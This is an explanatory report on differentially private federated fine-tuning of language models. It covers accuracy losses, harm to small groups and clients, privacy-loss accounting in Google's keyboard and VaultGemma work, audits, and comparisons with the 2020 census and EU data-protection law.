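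Xu and colleagues chose an ε of 25 after trying smaller values, because it gave the lowest and most stable training loss. The Census Bureau had likewise looked for a privacy budget that met its accuracy goals. Even at an ε of 25, the CRASS score fell by between 5 and 18 points with each of the seven federated training algorithms Xu and colleagues tried. Nearly all the CRASS scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests the test had only 44 questions, so any single drop is uncertain.

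Multiple-choice tests can also miss a decline in writing quality. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. With stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77 per cent shorter, at least 9 per cent less grammatical and at least 10 per cent less varied in their word pairs. The texts were also less useful for training classifiers, for instance to recognise causes of death from interviews with relatives. The study did not use federated training, but its results are also a concern for a hospital that wants a model to draft notes.

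### Why the papers are hard to compare

*Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that chooses whether to train A or B for each layer in each round. It favors the matrix whose training is expected to reduce the loss more. In tests with RoBERTa-large and six clients, it averaged 82.8 over six language scores at ε = 3. The best older method, RoLoRA, which trains B in one round and A in the next, averaged 75.3.

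RoLoRA does far worse in Kim and colleagues' study than in Liu and colleagues'. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, it scored 53.9 at ε = 1, little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues got 86.3 at the same ε with a smaller version of the same model. The two studies also rank the older methods differently. At ε = 1, Kim and colleagues found that freezing A beat RoLoRA on average, 71.9 to 65.4, but Liu and colleagues found RoLoRA better on all four tasks.

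Batch sizes, client numbers, learning rates and data splits differ between the studies, so a gain over the best baseline depends heavily on how well each team tuned that baseline. Results also vary between runs. On QNLI at ε = 1, Kim and colleagues' method scored 71.5 with a standard deviation of 12.5 over four runs.

Choosing the matrix is post-processing, which uses no extra privacy budget, only if the client computes its scores from noisy gradients. Kim and colleagues write that the choice is post-processing, but in their practical version each client evaluates its loss again on its own data, at slightly shifted weights. The client would need to add noise to those values too.

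### Image results

The 16.83-point gain at ε = 1 that Liu and colleagues report in their abstract comes from image classification. They fine-tuned Swin-B, a vision model with 88 million parameters, to sort small pictures into the 200 categories of the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. Eight clients held the pictures, each with mostly its own few categories, and four clients took part in each round.

| Training | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 categories | CIFAR-100, 100 categories |
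|---|---|---|
| Plain federated LoRA, no privacy | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| LA-LoRA, no privacy | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Plain private LoRA, ε = 1 | 30.2% | 56.0% |
| RoLoRA, ε = 1 | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| LA-LoRA, ε = 1 | 60.7% | 74.6% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, LA-LoRA scores 16.83 points higher than RoLoRA but 21.9 points lower than LA-LoRA trained without privacy. These results are weak evidence about language models, since LA-LoRA beat RoLoRA by 0.3 to 2.5 points on the language tasks at ε = 1.

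The amount of noise explains little of the accuracy loss. For Tiny-ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 0.098 at ε = 3 and 0.283 at ε = 1. Nearly tripling the noise lowered LA-LoRA's accuracy by only 1.3 points and plain private LoRA's by 0.4, whereas adding privacy had lowered them by 22 and 51 points. Clipping is a likely cause of the loss, because its effect doesn't depend on the noise multiplier.

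This also makes the benefit of smoothing puzzling. Smoothing alone raised plain private LoRA from 30.6 to 49.9 per cent at ε = 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of noise, but if tripling the noise hardly matters, halving it shouldn't either. Unlike pixels, the entries in these matrices also have no natural order, so there is no obvious reason why averaging neighbours should preserve the signal. The gain may well be real, but nobody has explained it convincingly.

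Federated training and privacy seem to reduce accuracy more together than separately. A smaller vision model, Swin-T, scored 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 in federated training without privacy. Private training with all the data in one place reached 76.1 per cent at the ε = 3 noise level, but private federated training with the same noise multiplier reached only 45.4 per cent. Accuracy also depends on how much the clients' data differ. When Liu and colleagues gave the clients a more similar mix of categories, LA-LoRA's score on Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 3 rose from 62.0 to 80.8 per cent, close to the score without privacy. A group of hospitals with similar data may therefore lose much less accuracy than a group with very different data.

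### Larger batches and smaller models

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest language model released so far with a differential privacy guarantee for all its training. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch, without federated learning. The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google used very large batches to keep the noise small in a model with a billion parameters, where it would otherwise be overwhelming. Each step used about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, so the noise in the average was only about 0.04 times the clipping length, compared with 290 times for the ten clients and their adapters. Training ran on 2,048 specialised chips for 100,000 steps, enough to go through Google's 13 trillion tokens of text about four times.

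Without privacy, doubling the batch size has about the same effect as doubling the number of steps, up to a point. Private training breaks this equivalence because each step adds a fresh dose of noise however many records it uses. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, therefore use the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, to predict how well a private model will learn. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted a function that predicts the loss. Their main findings are:

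- **Smaller models.** The best model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy.
- **Limits to computing power.** Beyond a certain point, more computing hardly improves the model unless the privacy budget or the number of people in the data also grows. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, that point comes at about 10²⁰ operations.
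- **Enough people.** To train a billion-parameter model optimally, a developer could use data from a billion people with an ε of about 10.

These laws concern training from scratch, and McKenna and colleagues leave open how they change for fine-tuning. A consortium that starts from a good public model needs to learn much less from its private data. But the reason for large batches applies to adapters too. A batch can't contain more records than the clients have, so a consortium with 5,000 notes can't overcome the noise just by adding chips.

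Even with these resources, VaultGemma still loses quality to private training. Gemma 3 is a newer Google model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
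| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as models trained without differential privacy were about five years earlier. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 is unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The gap is widest in recalling facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports scores for how many claims in a model's text are factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent, Gemma 3 scored 50.4 and GPT-2 scored 39.1.

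This is to be expected, because a differentially private model must not depend on a fact that appears in a single document, whether that fact is a patient's diagnosis or a minor poet's birthplace. In return, VaultGemma seems to keep its training text private. When Google prompted it with the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples, it never continued with the original text, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced the text at a detectable rate.

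A consortium that adds noise only during fine-tuning protects its own records but not the base model's training text. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The consortium may not mind this if the base model is public anyway, but its noise does not protect patients whose records leaked onto the web before the base model was trained.

### Who bears the loss

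An average score doesn't show whose results got worse. Suppose a consortium trains on batches of 10,000 patient messages, 20 of them in Welsh, with a noise multiplier of 1. The signal for anything the model needs to learn only for Welsh comes from those 20 messages, so it is at most 20 clipping lengths per batch, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of one clipping length. The signal for English can be about 500 times as strong. Batches of 500 would contain one Welsh message on average, and its signal would be no larger than the noise's standard deviation.

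Clipping adds to the disadvantage because it most reduces the influence of the records from which the model has most to learn. The base model probably predicts Welsh badly, so Welsh messages produce large gradients. If a Welsh gradient is ten times the clipping threshold and an English one is half the threshold, clipping removes 90 per cent of the Welsh gradient and none of the English one.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports the same pattern in practice, with smaller or minority groups often losing accuracy under private training. Some methods adjust the clipping length during training, and it can shrink enough to suppress the gradients of groups that are harder for the model to learn. The paper proposes a lower limit on the clipping length, which improved accuracy for the worst-served groups.

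Giving each group its own model doesn't necessarily help. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested this with artificial data that imitate real records. At strong privacy levels, separate models were less accurate and put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size, because its statistics had more noise relative to signal. But noise made no visible difference for one very simple model, apparently because its other errors were larger.

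*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, a 2026 study of pretrained language models, found that private training reduced stereotypes in tests that compared the probabilities a model assigned to different sentences. The improvement didn't carry over consistently to text generation or question answering.

The same arithmetic applies to small clients. Suppose a clinic with 100 records and a hospital with 10,000 each add noise to protect individual records, and each uses all its records in one batch. The noise in the clinic's average gradient is then a hundred times larger than in the hospital's. If the server weights the two equally, the clinic's noise dominates the result. If it weights them by number of records, the clinic gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and the joint model may learn little about the clinic's patients.

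Protecting whole clients gives the clinic more influence, because clipping then limits the hospital's update to the same length as the clinic's. But it also makes the noise much larger for everyone.

The studies of FedASK, LA-LoRA and DP-FedLoRA mainly report scores for a shared test set, so they don't show which clients gained from joining. Each client could find out whether it gained by comparing the joint adapter with one trained only on its own data, using records it kept out of training. Publishing those scores would release new statistics about confidential records, so the clients would need to add noise to the scores, as the Census Bureau did with its own accuracy figures.

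## Why is the privacy loss of federated training hard to count?

An operator can calculate the privacy loss of the simplest federated run in a few lines. Suppose every client takes part in each of 100 rounds, the server adds noise to the sum of the clipped updates, and the guarantee protects a whole client. With a noise multiplier of 10, each round has a loss of ρ = 1/(2 · 10²) = 0.005, so the run totals 0.5, which converts to an ε of about 5.8 when δ is one in a million. With a noise multiplier of 1, the total is 50 and ε is about 103 at the same δ. An attacker who sees every round's output and accepts a 1 per cent false alarm rate can detect a client's participation at most 9 per cent of the time with a multiplier of 10, but practically always with a multiplier of 1.

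Adding up the privacy loss is simple if the operator knows what one unit of data is, how often each unit took part, and which other computations used the same data. The totals reported for several published systems omit part of the loss.

### What counts as one unit

The ε of 5.8 comes from comparing the run with one in which a client sends zeros instead of its update. Google defines neighbouring datasets this way for its keyboard models. The census method instead compares two versions of one person's record. Under that definition, a client's new update can point in the opposite direction from the old one, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C, and ρ is four times as high. The table applies several definitions to the same 100 rounds with the same noise.

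| What changes between the two datasets | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| One client sends zeros | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| One client trains on different data | 2 | 12.5 |
| One patient's records disappear from three hospitals | 18 | 49.5 |

The last row is a worst case, since removing a patient could in principle reverse all three hospitals' updates and change the sum by 6C. One patient will rarely have that much influence, but a formal guarantee has to cover that case. If each hospital added the full amount of noise on its own, the three losses would add up to a ρ of only 6 and an ε of about 24.

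Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that their device-level guarantee holds for a person only if that person has one device. For someone who types on a phone and a tablet, the privacy-loss parameter ρ can be four times as high.

Under a record-level guarantee, the operator has to count training steps instead of rounds. If a hospital makes two passes over its notes in each of 100 rounds, every note is used in 200 noisy steps, and its ρ adds up across them.

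### The discount for random participation

Random sampling often makes the published ε for private training much smaller. If the training program picks records at random and keeps its choice secret, an attacker can't be sure that a given record was used in a given step, so each step reveals less.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analyse an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4. Each picture had a 33 per cent chance of being used in each step. An attacker who accepts a 10 per cent false alarm rate can detect that a picture was in the training data at most 61 per cent of the time. If every picture had been used in every step, adding up the privacy loss of each step would give a ρ of 11.3, and the same attacker could succeed 99.97 per cent of the time.

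The discount requires both randomness and secrecy. Participation isn't random, because phones join only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. In Google's older system, Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during the 38-day training of a Japanese model. Only 8.5 million contributed, and the server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. By 2020 Google had added noise to some keyboard models, but without uniform sampling it could not state a formal guarantee and relied on tests for memorised text.

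Google's newer system, which collects encrypted training data before training starts, could choose contributions at random. But the operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Daly and colleagues don't claim the lower privacy loss that random selection can provide. They suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or loading more than a round needs so that the operator can't tell which ones the program used.

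If every hospital in a consortium joins every round, there is no random selection of clients to reduce the privacy loss counted at the client level. Random selection of records can still reduce the loss counted at the record level if each hospital draws its own batches and keeps them secret. The calculation by Gomez and colleagues assumes that each record enters each batch independently with the same probability. It doesn't cover ordinary training software, which usually shuffles the records and divides them into equal batches.

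### Noise that cancels

Google needed a way to limit privacy loss without random sampling. Its method adds noise in each round that partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds. A model in training is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so the noise in that running total matters more than the noise in any single update.

Suppose training has two rounds, the clipping length is 1, each client joins once and the target is ρ = 0.5. With independent noise, each round needs noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the running total after two rounds has a standard deviation of 1.41. Now suppose the server adds fresh noise in the second round but also subtracts half of the first round's noise. An attacker can undo the subtraction by adding half of the first output to the second, which gives a second noisy measurement of the first round's updates. To keep ρ at 0.5,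 the server has to make all the noise 12 per cent larger. The noise in the running total still has a standard deviation of only 1.25.

The gain disappears if a client joins both rounds. The running total then has noise of 2.00 with independent noise and 2.02 with cancelling noise. Google therefore uses a timer on each phone to make it wait before joining again, for between one and six days in the published runs. The privacy loss then depends on the most rounds any phone joined and the fewest rounds between two appearances by the same phone.

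*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first production model with a formal privacy guarantee to February 2022. The model suggested the next word to people typing in Spanish, and its guarantee had a ρ of 0.81. The table shows five of the next-word models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues later trained, all with a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone joined | Fewest rounds between | ρ |
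|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| US English, 2-day timer | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
| US English, 6-day timer | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

Small populations get weaker guarantees because training uses up the available phones sooner. At 6,500 phones per round, a language with a million phones runs out of new phones after about 150 rounds. Starting from a model trained on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds, which also lowered the privacy loss. For a second group of seven models, which re-rank candidate words as people type, the reported ε ranges from 5.13 to 9.56 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

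The simple sum understates the privacy loss for these noise multipliers. For a phone that joins four times with a multiplier of 7, it gives a ρ of about 0.04, roughly a twelfth of the German model's 0.48. In 2023 Google added noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and built each running total from a few blocks. Every update is part of roughly ten blocks, and each noisy block counts as a release.

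McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that a better noise pattern alone cut the ρ of one production model from 0.52 to 0.24. But the pattern has to suit the number of rounds between a phone's appearances, and a timer doesn't fix that number in advance because training speed varies. Google could calculate the exact loss only after training ended.

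The newer system avoids this by collecting all the uploads first and then scheduling each phone's uploads as far apart as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone's data entered more than three rounds, and those rounds were at least 1,822 apart. Under the older system, a phone's data entered up to eight rounds, at least 561 apart. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the newer system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the older one would have needed 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with a ρ of 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model, whose ρ was 0.641.

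Hospitals that all join every round can't space out their participation, but they could wait many steps before reusing each note.

### Two matrices and unequal budgets

An adapter has two matrices, and a client that adds noise to each separately makes two releases per round. In DP-FedLoRA, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the Google team) set the noise for a single release of each matrix. If each release has an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, with correctly calibrated noise, its ρ is about 0.018. Over 100 rounds, the 200 releases have a total ρ of about 3.6, which converts to an ε of about 18. Adding up the ε values instead would give 200. A client can avoid the extra release by clipping both matrices together as one long update and adding noise once.

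A consortium may also want to give its clients different budgets. If each client adds its own noise, a psychiatric clinic can simply add more than an eye clinic. If the server adds the noise, the psychiatric clinic can instead clip its updates to half the usual length, which cuts its ρ to a quarter.

In *FedMentor*, Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025) vary the privacy budget ε by topic across three clients, each holding a collection of social media posts related to mental health. They set ε to 0.5 for the collection on interpersonal risk factors, which they consider the most sensitive, and to 1.5 and 2.0 for the other two. After local training, each client adds normally distributed noise to its adapter, with more noise for a smaller ε.

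However, the published algorithm has no clipping step, so nothing limits how far one person's posts can move the adapter. Without such a limit, no amount of normal noise gives a finite ε. The noise is also small. For the most sensitive client, its largest standard deviation is 0.024 in the first round. With δ at one in 100,000, that would give an ε of 0.5 only if the entire update were shorter than about 0.0025. An update that changes a million numbers by 0.00001 each is four times that length.

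The accounting has other gaps. When a quality score falls below a threshold, the server cuts the noise by a fifth, which raises ρ by 56 per cent for each later round. The clients also report their quality scores without noise. Sarwar and Roy Dipta acknowledge that they don't add up the loss over their eight rounds and didn't test the protection with attacks. The stated ε values set the amount of noise but don't guarantee a limit on the privacy loss. One of their models had identical scores for safety, relevance and similarity to reference texts at ε values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which suggests that the noise had little effect.

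### Trial runs and later adapters

Before the main run, an operator usually tries several learning rates and clipping lengths. These trials add to the privacy loss if they use the private records and the participants see the results. Twenty trial runs and a final run, each with a ρ of 0.5, have a total ρ of 10.5, which converts to an ε of about 35.

Xu and colleagues at Google say they don't count the privacy loss from a modest amount of such tuning. They tuned with small groups of 500 phones and found that the best learning rate and clipping length were much the same across languages, so tuning seemed unnecessary. A consortium could choose its settings on public text, or let the server adjust the clipping length during training from a noisy estimate of the typical update length. The second method adds a little privacy loss, which the operator can count, but it isn't reliable. One German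 keyboard model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

Training again on the same data also adds to the privacy loss. If the consortium trains a new adapter on all its notes every three months, with a ρ of 0.5 each time, the total ρ after two years is 4 and ε is about 19. If each adapter used only notes written since the previous one, each note would be used only once, but the loss for a patient who keeps returning would still grow.

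Privacy loss adds up across the keyboard models in the same way. Google lists a separate ρ for each model, including 0.48 for the German next-word model and 0.89 for the German re-ranking model. Both train on German-language phones, so a phone that took part in both could have a total ρ of 1.37. A feature that completes longer phrases adds no privacy loss, because it reuses the next-word model without further training.

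### Dropouts, crashes and rounding

If clients add shares of the noise under secure aggregation, the protection depends on how many of them finish the round. Suppose ten clients each add a tenth of the planned noise variance and three lose their connection. The sum then has 70 per cent of the planned variance, and the round's ρ is 43 per cent higher than planned. Clients can add extra noise in advance, which reduces accuracy, or the protocol can withhold the sum unless enough of them finish. Interruptions are common on phones. During the Japanese training run, 6.5 million phones received a task at least once but never completed one. In the two 2023 keyboard models with secure aggregation, the server added all the noise after summing, so dropouts didn't weaken the noise, but the server saw the exact sum.

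A crash can also add to the privacy loss, because repeating a round with fresh noise releases information from the same data again. Google's newer system prevents this by controlling where a program may restart. If a program publishes a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it can resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

Secure aggregation also works only with whole numbers, so each client must scale its update and round the result. Rounding can make the update longer than the clipping length, which raises the sensitivity. The accounting for the keyboard models includes this effect. For the consortium's adapters, which have 8.4 million numbers and a clipping length of 1, the same formula gives a maximum length of about 1.76 if clients round to thousandths, which would triple ρ. Rounding to ten-thousandths raises ρ by only about 2 per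 cent but makes each upload larger.

Sums of whole numbers can also overflow. Secure aggregation counts up to a fixed maximum and then starts again from zero, so one client could change the sum enormously by pushing it past the maximum. The deployed version of Google's software had no explicit check for overflow, but Xu and colleagues calculated that the chance of one was less than 2 in 10²⁷.

### Sharing answers instead of adapters

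In FedCoFiT, a method by Abourayya and colleagues, clients never send adapters at all. One round works as follows:

1. Each client fine-tunes its own model and uses it to answer a shared set of public prompts, 500 in the main tests.
2. The server converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar answers. For each prompt, it picks the answer closest to the centre of the largest group.
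3. The server sends the chosen answers back, and each client trains on them along with its own data.

In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the clients exchanged about 6 megabytes over the whole run, compared with 3 to 21 gigabytes for methods that exchange adapters. The model followed instructions slightly better than models trained with those methods.

Abourayya and colleagues prove a record-level guarantee for this method, but the protection comes entirely from local training. If each client fine-tunes with clipping and noise, its answers are post-processing, so it can answer any number of prompts without further privacy loss. If a client trains without noise, the theorem doesn't apply, and a model that has memorised a patient's note could repeat it in an answer. They report no ε for the benchmark comparison, so it doesn't show how good the answers are when clients add noise.

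The theorem also adds up the ε values of all rounds, so twenty rounds with an ε of 1 each would total 20. If the clients tracked ρ for normally distributed noise, the total ε for the same rounds would be about 4.7.

In the main tests, the public prompts came from the same datasets as the training examples, although the clients didn't train on them. A hospital couldn't share its patients' real questions as public prompts, and the method did worse when the prompts differed strongly in format from the training data.

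### Reporting the result

After calculating the total privacy loss, an operator still has to report it in a form that others can compare. The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues address such privacy claims. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy* describes their "differential privacy pyramid", which sets out key considerations and potential hazards. According to Terada and colleagues, the guidelines also explain that the full curve of ε and δ pairs gives more information than a single pair but is harder to interpret and compare.

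Gomez and colleagues propose a middle course in a paper accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning. They would report one number, μ, from a version of the guarantee called Gaussian differential privacy. A guarantee of μ means that the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling which of two normal curves a number came from when their means are μ standard deviations apart, as in the test on Jessie's census record. When the noise is normal and there is no sampling discount, μ equals √(2ρ). Of the runs at the start of this section, the one with a noise multiplier of 10 therefore has a μ of 1, and the one with a multiplier of 1 has a μ of 10.

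| μ | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% |
| 1 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% |

A smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee, but a smaller ε may not if δ also differs. With normally distributed noise, an ε of 8 with a δ of one in a billion corresponds to a μ of 1.26, while an ε of 6 with a δ of one in 100,000 corresponds to a μ of 1.31, so the guarantee with the larger ε is stronger.

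For training with random sampling, μ gives a conservative approximation of the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues compute the exact privacy curve with accounting software, find the smallest μ whose curve bounds it, and measure the gap. As a rule of thumb, the fit is good when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. The LA-LoRA image experiments used much smaller multipliers, so an operator with similar settings would have to check the fit or publish the full curve.

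Terada and colleagues object that μ isn't on the familiar scale of ε and can be loose for other kinds of noise. Gomez and colleagues prove that a method described only by one pair of ε and δ, with δ above zero, may have no finite μ. A consortium that uses FedCoFiT would therefore do better to record ρ or μ for its local training than the pairs of ε and δ in the theorem.

### Testing the claim

Even correct accounting doesn't show that the software adds the right noise. An empirical audit tests this by attacking the training program:

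1. The auditor creates a test record that should be easy to detect, such as an unusual string of words.
2. The auditor trains many models, half of them with the test record.
3. An attack guesses from each model whether the record was in the training data.
4. The auditor compares the detection and false alarm rates with the limit that the stated ε allows.

Suppose an operator claims an ε of 1 with a negligible δ. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack detects the record in 300 of the first group and raises 50 false alarms in the second. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, an ε of 1 allows a detection rate of at most 13.6 per cent, but the attack reaches 30 per cent. The claim is false, and the true ε is at least about 1.5 after allowing for chance.

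If the attack fails, the claim may still be false, because a better attack might succeed. The strongest audits let the attacker choose the entire training set. Gomez and colleagues report that the limits calculated by accounting software for DP-SGD nearly match the results of such audits, so the limits are close to the true privacy loss in the worst case. Training thousands of language models takes a lot of computation, but auditors can reduce it by planting many test records in one run.

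An audit could probably catch the missing clipping step in FedMentor, since a record that produces a huge gradient would move the adapter much further than the noise does. It could also show that DP-FedLoRA's noise is half of what the stated ε requires, by comparing two updates that point in opposite directions. But an audit of one training program would not reveal earlier trial runs, later adapters trained on the same notes, or a patient whose records are at three hospitals. The operator has to count those from its own records of how it used the data.

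## What can an operator take from the census case?

An operator that can count its privacy loss still has to decide whether to add noise and whom the noise should protect. The Census Bureau faced that decision in public. Michael Hawes, who chaired the August 2026 session on the noise ban, advised the Bureau on privacy while it was adopting the method. In *Implementing Differential Privacy*, Hawes (2020) drew seven lessons from the experience and suggested that corporations might find it instructive. The article appeared in spring 2020, more than a year before the Bureau settled its privacy budget, so it could raise questions such as whose uses of the data should come first but could not report how the answers worked out. Critics have since reported much of that.

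The table compares the 2020 census with a group of organisations that train an adapter together. The comparison is an inference from the evidence on each side, not a published finding.

| | 2020 census | Joint adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the release | Everyone | Whoever the design allows: the server, other clients, customers |
| Numbers released per protected person | About 23 in the characteristics file | About 170 per patient per round, for ten hospitals with 5,000 patients each |
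| What the attacker must know | A list of names, or in the worst case nearly everyone else's record | A suspected text or its opening words, or the partners' updates |
| One release or many | A few, from one count every ten years | One every round, and more for each new adapter |
| Unit of privacy | One person | A note, a patient, a device or an institution |
| Legal duty | Publish nothing that identifies a respondent | Protect personal data by adequate means |
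| Alternatives to formal noise | Coarsening, suppression, swapping | Restricted access, secure aggregation, contracts, training alone |
| Who loses accuracy | Small places and small groups | Small clients and rare kinds of text |
| Who can change the decision | The Bureau's policy committee, and since 2026 the Commerce Department | The operator and its clients |

### Who can attack, and with what

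The biggest difference between the two cases is that an operator can keep most people from seeing most of its numbers. Anyone can download a census table, so all of its protection has to come from changing the numbers. In federated training, secure aggregation can hide each client's update from the server, the members can keep the finished adapter to themselves, and customers may receive only the model's answers. Each restriction rules out some attacks, so noise is less urgent for an operator than it was for the Bureau. The restrictions don't help against the members, who receive the combined adapter after every round.

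The 2020 characteristics file has about 7.5 billion statistics on 331 million people, or 23 per person, and the 2010 tables had nearly 500 per person. If ten hospitals with 5,000 patients each train the adapter from the earlier noise example, which has 8.4 million numbers, each new version contains about 170 numbers per patient, and 100 rounds produce 100 versions. The census and adapter figures are not equivalent, because a census count is the answer to an exact question about a small group, while each number in an adapter mixes text from every patient. Attacks on finished adapters have also been much less successful than the attack on the 2010 tables. But aggregation alone does not protect people in either case, since the census tables failed because the Bureau published so many totals, and an adapter is also a very large set of totals.

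The worst-case attacker, who knows everyone else's data, is unlikely in the census, and the National Academies object that differential privacy protects against any attack, however improbable. In a consortium of three hospitals, only two would have to cooperate to become that attacker, compared with nine in a consortium of ten. An operator with few clients should therefore take the worst case more seriously than the Bureau's critics did.

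The census tables have to protect people for 72 years, until the National Archives opens the individual records, and nobody can recall a published table. An operator's privacy loss grows with each training round and each new adapter, but the operator can stop training and can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. It can't recall an adapter that the members have already downloaded.

### Who loses accuracy

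The Bureau bore the legal risk of a disclosure, while people outside it had to work with the errors. According to the National Academies, the Bureau doesn't seem to have fully recognised the problem with places that don't fit its geographic hierarchy until December 2019, when users showed that those figures were much less accurate. A policy brief from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research (2025) warns that differential privacy can distort statistics, especially for small subgroups, and advises policymakers not to assume that it is always the ethical choice. The clinic with 100 records and the patients who write in Welsh would be in the same position as the small towns. The clinic can leave the consortium if the joint model doesn't serve it, but its patients have no say in that decision.

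Post-processing was a large source of census error that has no counterpart in adapter training. Hawes (2020) told local planners in a February 2020 presentation, *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Decennial Census*, that it caused much more error than the noise did. In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy (2026) trace this to the Bureau's early decision to require lists of whole people, made mainly because it lacked the time to rewrite its other software. Most of the complaints about quality came from that requirement. Adapter weights can be negative or fractional, so an operator can leave its noisy numbers as they are. Census blocks with children but no adults are therefore little guide to how a private adapter would fail.

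An operator can still repeat the Bureau's mistake by choosing the format before accounting for noise. A consortium might choose rank-16 adapters on 64 matrices because its software already supports them. Rank-4 adapters on 16 matrices of the same size have about 524,000 parameters instead of 8.4 million, so the noise vector would be a quarter as long. The smaller adapters might learn more with noise even if they learn less without it, and the consortium should test this before it commits to a format.

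In another respect, an adapter suits differential privacy better than a census does. The National Academies note that Google and Microsoft have used the method for products that don't have to support redistricting or answer an almost unlimited range of questions. They also report that Britain's statistics office tested it on mortality data and found that independent noise worked best for a limited set of outputs known in advance. A training run with a fixed number of rounds and one purpose has such a set of outputs. *Position* (2024), a paper on differential privacy in the US government, adds that large technology companies have kept to targeted tasks and had experts oversee them.

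### What the law requires

Title 13 strictly forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent, but it doesn't require a formal privacy guarantee. Employees swear a lifelong oath, and Hawes's presentation lists penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. It also quotes a 1982 Supreme Court decision that leaves the Bureau no discretion over whether to disclose protected data. The law doesn't define "identify," however. The National Academies point out that it could refer only to names and addresses, or also to traits such as race, or even to facts about everyone on a block. Under the same wording, the Bureau swapped households in 2010 and added differentially private noise in 2020, and the 2026 order now forbids both.

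The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. It was unclear whether a trained model could be anonymous, so Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to judge each model case by case. Models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as Varytimidou quotes it in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, it should be very unlikely that anyone could directly or indirectly identify the people whose data went into the model, or extract their data from it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*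 adds that regulators should assess how likely extraction is in light of older European guidance on anonymisation, which asks whether someone could single out a person. The GDPR does not apply to a model that passes, although the EDPB (2025) told a webinar that the bar is high.

None of this requires differential privacy. The law firm William Fry lists it as one measure among several, alongside replacing names with codes and explaining clearly how a system uses personal data. But a formal guarantee provides unusually direct evidence for the regulators' test, because the test depends on how likely identification is. European law protects people, so the guarantee would have to cover everything about a patient, not just single notes.

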